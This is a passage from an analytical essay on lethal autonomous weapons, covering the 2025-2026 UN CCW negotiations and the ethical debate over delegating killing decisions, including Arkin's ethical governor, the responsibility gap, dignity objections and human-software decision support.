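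The experts' draft of December 2025 covered weapons that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator", so it did not cover most decision-support systems. It would have banned the use of autonomous weapons whose effects an attacker could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also called for measures against automation bias and for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that leaves open how much control each context needs.

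In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC supported a later draft, from July, as a basis for negotiations but asked for two additions, one of which was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to wounded or surrendering soldiers.

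The other would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon, while a tank remains a military objective. The restriction would remove the need for the weapon to predict how people will use an object, which is difficult. It would also rule out some lawful targets, including Blue's warehouse if it was an ordinary building before Red filled it with fuel.

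#### What the September talks removed

The experts finished their work in the first week of September 2026. IANS, citing a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours of the final day revising the document behind closed doors. Human Rights Watch identified further deletions.

| Subject | Before the final revisions | Final report |
|---|---|---|
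| Human judgement and control | Required for compliance with the law | Kept |
| Predictable and reliable operation | Required | Removed |
| Explainability and traceability | Included | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | Required | Removed |
| Human review of targets identified by AI | Required before an attack | Removed |
| Design and development | Included | References removed |

The clause on human review could have had the greatest effect, because it would have left little room for weapons that select targets by themselves if it applied to every target. Losing explainability and traceability also matters because investigators need to reconstruct a decision before they can hold anyone responsible for it.

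Even so, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the final text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The text kept the general requirement of human control, and negotiators could have restored the details later.

#### The November Review Conference

The main question at the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November, was whether to open those negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a protocol or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs the technology.

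That argument would be stronger if states agreed on what existing law requires. If the law already obliges a human to evaluate each attack, a treaty could mostly write down that rule; otherwise, states that want such a duty need a new one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes a debate among negotiators over whether the new agreement should "clarify" or "codify" the law, with new rules only "where necessary".

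Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes in detail how the proposal was weakened. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon, this had become a "framework protocol", a term that puzzled delegates. By about two on Saturday morning, the proposal was only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed.

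States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. JURIST reports that the Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate binding rules.

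Thöni has a point, since the talks continue with a mandate to write something. But Russia and the United States can still block a binding text. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons will have to look elsewhere. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions did so before, negotiating treaties outside the convention in 1997 and 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither, and a new treaty on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that accepted it.

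## The ethics of delegating a decision to kill

Even a treaty that settled the law would leave open whether it is wrong to let a machine choose whom to kill. Some armed forces already do this. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in about 2024. It was probably the first time autonomous drones had killed anyone. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones flying beyond their operators' control killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports that developers had trained the drones to attack fuel canisters, and that one miscalculated its path and exploded near people running for shelter.

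Defenders of autonomous weapons hope that improved versions would kill fewer innocent people than soldiers do. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has argued for this view and built a prototype of the safeguard such weapons would need.

### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory called its prototype an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The prototype sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon.

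Suppose a drone's software proposes to bomb Red's fuel tankers. The governor first turns sensor data into statements such as "target identified", "inside the permitted zone" and "near a hospital". It checks these against prohibitions from the law of war and the rules for the mission, and a single violation stops the attack. The absence of a prohibition is not enough, as Arkin explained in a 2017 paper for UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, so the governor then looks for a human commander's order to attack this kind of target. Finally, it searches for the weapon and release point that would destroy the tankers with the least harm to bystanders, and holds fire if even that harm is too great.

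In one simulation, the governor stopped a drone from bombing enemy soldiers at a funeral because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, it found a way to bomb a convoy without hitting a hospital or an apartment block, though the strike might kill the people in a taxi.

The system still relied on human judgement, in a table by Arkin's team that rated a target's military importance from 1 to 5. The table allowed no harm to bystanders at 1 and even "high" harm at 5. These values were hypothetical, but any real governor would need such values, and a commander who entered 5 for every junior fighter would make the machine very permissive. The prototype also assumed that the drone could tell soldiers from civilians. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in such projects to the Pentagon and "get little or no feedback".

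### Half as many wrongful strikes

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, does not expect robots to behave perfectly in war, only better than soldiers. The argument has three premises:

1. Fewer wrongful deaths is better.
2. Autonomous weapons can cause fewer wrongful deaths than soldiers do.
3. Nothing else about using them outweighs that gain.

If all three are true, armed forces should use these weapons once they are good enough. A thought experiment helps test them. Blue's human crews make 20 wrongful strikes in every 1,000, each killing one person they had no right to attack. A new autonomous drone makes 10.

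Hardly anyone would reject the first premise, though the gain would disappear if Blue used the drone to carry out twice as many strikes.

It also matters who the victims are. Suppose the strikes take place around a town of 10,000 civilians, 100 of whom use crutches. The crews are equally likely to kill any civilian by mistake, so each runs a 0.2% risk. The drone mistakes crutches for rifles, and all ten of its victims come from the hundred. Their risk rises to 10%, while everyone else's falls to zero. Simpson and Müller (2015) argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that the crucial question is whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly. They defend autonomous weapons, but not by adding up lives as Arkin does. By their standard, Blue should probably fix the problem with crutches before using the drone, even if people die in the meantime.

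Some defenders of autonomous weapons set a lower standard than Arkin does. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) argues that a state must deploy an autonomous weapon even if it only matches the record of crewed systems, because it spares soldiers lethal, psychological and moral risk. Blue's crews fly their drones from a distant base, so the gain for them would be mainly psychological. That gain could still be real, since *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) notes that drone pilots suffer from fatigue and emotional distress.

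### Could a machine do better?

Arkin has several reasons to think so. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is sure of its target. Its designers can leave out fear and anger. It need not fall into "scenario fulfillment", the distortion of evidence that advisers suspected aboard the Vincennes. Soldiers often fail to meet ethical standards. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about 10% admitted mistreating civilians, and 17% agreed that all civilians should be treated as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreatment.

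The survey is weak evidence about wrongful strikes, because it counted needless damage to property and hitting or kicking someone. Anger is also only one cause of wrongful deaths. The strike on the school at Minab seems to have begun with an outdated file, and a machine incapable of anger would probably have bombed the school too if it had used that file.

Calm may even be dangerous. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that systematic, unemotional killing leads to more violence and erodes the restraint of the people who carry it out. One of Arkin's own sources supports this concern, reporting that only 15% of American soldiers interviewed in the Second World War had fired at enemy positions, though 80% had had the chance. Historians dispute that figure, but if soldiers hold back at all, a machine that fires whenever its rules permit would remove an unwritten restraint on killing.

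#### Reading a scene

Arkin, writing for UNODA, listed the difficulties of turning ethical rules into code. The rules are abstract, their terms mean different things in different contexts, and they often conflict. In 2017 he thought ethical software might be ready for the battlefield in a decade or two.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, doubts that more data or computing power will be enough in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers have to infer which. Ramos learned how hard this is while leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers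 were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions but never make them. The story supports only the first part of that conclusion. Ramos thinks that software that compared the reports and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, which is a good argument for decision support. But human judgement failed on that ridge despite excellent information, as Arkin would expect. To show that a machine should not have decided, Ramos must also argue that it would have done worse, or that something besides the result matters.

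The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue more generally that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, because following any list, however carefully drafted, will be plainly wrong in some cases. John Danaher replies in *Should we stop killer robots* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) that programmers need not write the list, because a machine can learn from many examples. This is a good reply, but it makes the machine harder to check. Blue can read Arkin's prohibitions line by line, but it can judge a learned rule mainly by how the drone behaves.

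#### Proving it

Blue would need about 2,300 trials of the drone and another 2,300 of its crews to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 1% and 2%. The trials would have to be exercises in which the organisers know who is a civilian.

The results would hold only for opponents like those in the exercises, as KataGo's defeats at Go showed. Once Red learns that the drone never bombs near cemeteries, it can park its tankers in one. Blue would then lose some targets, but no civilians would die. It would be worse if Red tricked the drone into killing civilians, for example by leaving a decoy tanker beside a crowded shelter. If Red tries this in half of all strikes and raises the drone's error rate in those from 1% to 3%, the average is 2% and the drone is no better than the crews. Red can fool crews too, so a fair test would compare the drone and the crews against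 opponents who are trying to cause mistakes.

### Who answers for the ten?

Suppose the drone also passes this test, and Blue starts to use it. Ten people still die wrongfully in every 1,000 strikes. Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that nobody could fairly be held responsible for such deaths if the weapon is sufficiently autonomous. Philosophers call this the responsibility gap.

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. He argues that nobody can fairly be held responsible. The programmers had warned that the aircraft might attack the wrong people, and they could not have predicted this attack. The commander sent the aircraft but did not control its choice. Nobody can punish the aircraft, because punishment requires suffering and the aircraft cannot suffer.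 If a machine could truly suffer, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending it. Yet Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, and writes that otherwise "we treat our enemy like vermin".

One reply is that artillery shells also go astray, and the officer who orders the barrage is responsible for taking that risk. Sparrow agrees, and says the same of the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007. The responsibility gap arises only as weapons begin to choose targets for reasons that their orders do not determine. Blue's drone may never reach that point, since it could halve the number of mistakes just by telling tankers from buses more reliably. A comparison with landmines is less helpful to the drone's defenders, since Sparrow condemns anti-personnel mines partly because nobody takes responsibility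 for deciding whom they kill.

Simpson and Müller argue that there would be no responsibility gap even if the machines were more independent. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act for themselves without being fully responsible. Simpson and Müller answer that the adults who armed and led a child soldier are plainly responsible for the killings the child commits.

They do accept that there may be nobody to blame. If engineers build a bridge to a sensible standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, the deaths may be nobody's fault. Similarly, a company that sells a malaria drug is responsible for the hallucinations the drug causes, but is not to blame if they stay within a justified limit, such as one patient in 1,000. If a regulator had good grounds to allow one wrongful strike in 100, Blue would be responsible for the drone's ten victims but might still not be to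 blame. Having nobody to blame would be hard on the victims' families, but the same can happen after an honest human mistake.

Who should be held responsible is a separate problem, with several proposed solutions. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017) argues that programmers keep enough control over how a weapon learns to be responsible for it. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues for sharing responsibility across the whole chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", in which a person of high standing agrees in advance to accept responsibility for whatever the machine does. A general who had to sign for the drone would have a strong reason to ask how Blue had tested it. But the signature would mean little unless the general was free to refuse and someone could impose a penalty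 afterwards. Without any such arrangement, Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own.

### Dignity

Other critics would object to autonomous weapons however safe they proved to be. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who wants a ban for the sake of "human morality, dignity, justice, and law". It also quotes Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, who called the use of force by unmanned systems in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity". Police work differs from war, where soldiers may kill enemies who pose no immediate threat, but Heyns (2017) later examined weapons whose on-board computers determine whom to attack in armed conflict.

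The objection to delegating a decision to kill rests on the idea that somebody ought to consider whether a person must die before anyone kills them. A machine that matches shapes and heat to a pattern does not consider anything. The objection applies to targeting people, not missiles or empty vehicles, so ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renews the call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

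Artillery creates a problem for this argument, because a crew that shells a map reference does not consider each cook and driver standing there. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, ask whether such concerns are any different from those about long-distance weapons that people guide. Sharkey (2018) advises critics not to rely on dignity alone, because other weapons compromise it too. A defender can answer that the gunners at least chose that place at that moment, whereas a mine or a searching drone kills whoever turns up. That difference is real, though it would matter little to the people killed.

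The ten extra people whom Blue's crews kill in every 1,000 strikes are a harder problem. They have dignity too, and a frightened soldier who shoots a civilian by mistake does not respect it. Sparrow later conceded in *Robots and Respect* that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit, but he defended the intuition that something about it is still wrong. His position seems more plausible than an absolute ban that would apply no matter how many lives the drone saved.

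### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have a second argument, about motives. Most people would be uneasy about a soldier who attacked only lawful targets but did so out of racism, or one who could not feel the force of moral reasons. An autonomous weapon is like the second soldier, because it might attack all the right people but never because doing so was right. Semler (2025) places the three among philosophers who think that moral judgement requires conscious experience, so their objection would not apply to a conscious machine.

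Danaher, in Philosophical Disquisitions, compares a soldier with sound moral judgement, who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, with a machine that has no moral judgement but picks the wrong target 5% of the time. It is hard to justify choosing the soldier just for having better motives. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser largely accept this. They see killing for bad reasons, or for none, as a serious objection that a large enough benefit could outweigh. They apply the same reasoning to landmines. A mine that could tell soldiers from civilians would choose its victims without moral reasons, a fault ordinary mines lack, but it would still be an improvement because it would spare civilians.

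Perhaps the reasons need only come from the people who use the weapon. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, rejects objections that rest on machines not being human, and thinks it is a mistake to say that machines make decisions. On this view, Blue's commander decides. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) replies that the weapon still transforms the role of human decision-makers. A commander who launches the drone at dusk to protect a village has a good reason to launch it, but no view about the particular man it finds at three in the morning.

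### If the drone never made a mistake

The positions lead to different verdicts on the drone:

| Position | 10 wrongful strikes instead of 20 | No wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Arkin | Use it, if the record holds in war | Use it |
| Simpson and Müller | Permissible if the risk is fairly shared and regulated | Permissible |
| Sparrow | Wrong if it is too autonomous for anyone to answer for the ten | Little left to object to |
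| Asaro, on dignity | Wrong, even though crews kill ten more | Still wrong |
| Purves, Jenkins and Strawser | A serious objection, which ten lives may outweigh | The objection remains but is easier to outweigh |

Sparrow wants someone to be answerable for lawful deaths as well as wrongful ones. But if the drone attacked only lawful targets within its orders, the commander could fairly answer for all the deaths. The objections about dignity and reasons would still apply, because they don't depend on the drone making mistakes.

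Another objection remains. Arkin's premises cover only wrongful deaths, but enemy soldiers are people too, and many are conscripts. A perfect drone would kill every one it was allowed to, including some whom a tired or reluctant soldier would have let go.

Arkin's argument also compares the machine with unaided people. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* uses the same standard, the average human soldier. But Blue could install the drone's software in its crews' control room and let it warn them of mistakes. If the crews then made only five wrongful strikes in 1,000, the drone's rate of ten in 1,000 would be a reason not to use it. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, favours this kind of research to improve the ethical performance of human decision-makers.

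### When a person still approves

Decision support answers all three objections to the drone only if a person considers the target, has reasons for attacking it and can answer for the result, which requires time to think. InDepthNews' *The Race to Keep War Under Human Control* describes a situation in which an officer approves hundreds of recommendations at a few seconds each. That officer has not considered whether any of those people must die, so anyone who rejects the drone on grounds of dignity should reject this arrangement too.

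Nominal approval may also be unfair to the officer who gives it. Sparrow noted in 2007 that fighter pilots might come to depend on software that marks aircraft as friend or foe, and asked whether they would be responsible if the software was wrong. When approval is nominal, a named officer takes the blame for choices he or she had no real chance to make, while the commanders who set the pace may escape blame.

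#### Losing the habit of judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach US Army officers, worry that relying on software could cause "moral deskilling", even when its advice is good. They draw on Aristotle, who thought that people become just by doing just acts. Practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and choose well, also comes from practice. Officers who routinely accept a machine's answers get less practice and may lose this ability, even if those answers are better than their own would have been. Ringquist and Thompson do not want officers to refuse the software, since ignoring a useful tool can also be imprudent.

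They argue from philosophy and do not measure the effect, so its size is unknown. Even if it is large, the software could still be worth having. Suppose that Blue's crews made 20 wrongful strikes in 1,000 before they had the software and make 10 with its advice, but that after years of relying on it they would make 40 without it. The advice still saves lives overall unless it is unavailable for more than a third of strikes. However, Red can choose when to jam the software, and may do so in the battle where Blue most needs good judgement. Crews also need that judgement while the software is working, to notice a case it was not built for.

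Blue could keep its crews in practice by having them decide some real strikes alone. If they did this for a tenth of strikes and kept their old error rate, wrongful strikes would rise from 10 in 1,000 to 11, and one more person would die so that the crews could practise. Recorded cases and exercises would be a better way to practise, if commanders set aside the time.

#### Overruling a better adviser

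If software makes half as many mistakes as an officer, it might seem that the officer should always give way. In fact, it depends on what they disagree about. Take a set of hard cases in which half the people are fighters and the other half civilians. The software identifies 90% of them correctly and the officer 80%, and their errors are unrelated. These are the chances that the person is a civilian:

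| | Software identifies a fighter | Software identifies a civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Officer identifies a fighter | 3% | 69% |
| Officer identifies a civilian | 31% | 97% |

When the officer judges a person to be a civilian and the software classifies them as a fighter, the software is probably right. But an attack would still have a 31% chance of killing a civilian, so the officer should normally overrule the software and hold fire. When the officer judges the person to be a fighter and the software classifies them as a civilian, that chance is 69%, and the officer should not attack without strong evidence that the software lacks. In effect, the officer and the software should each be able to veto an attack.

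Vetoing a strike can also lead to deaths. If the "fighter" may be about to detonate a bomb in a market, the officer has to weigh a 31% chance of killing a civilian against a larger chance that many people in the market will die. The software's better record is a good reason to trust its 69% estimate, but not a reason to defer to it on how to weigh those lives against each other. An officer who thinks the weights in its table are wrong may reject a strike that the software rates as acceptable.
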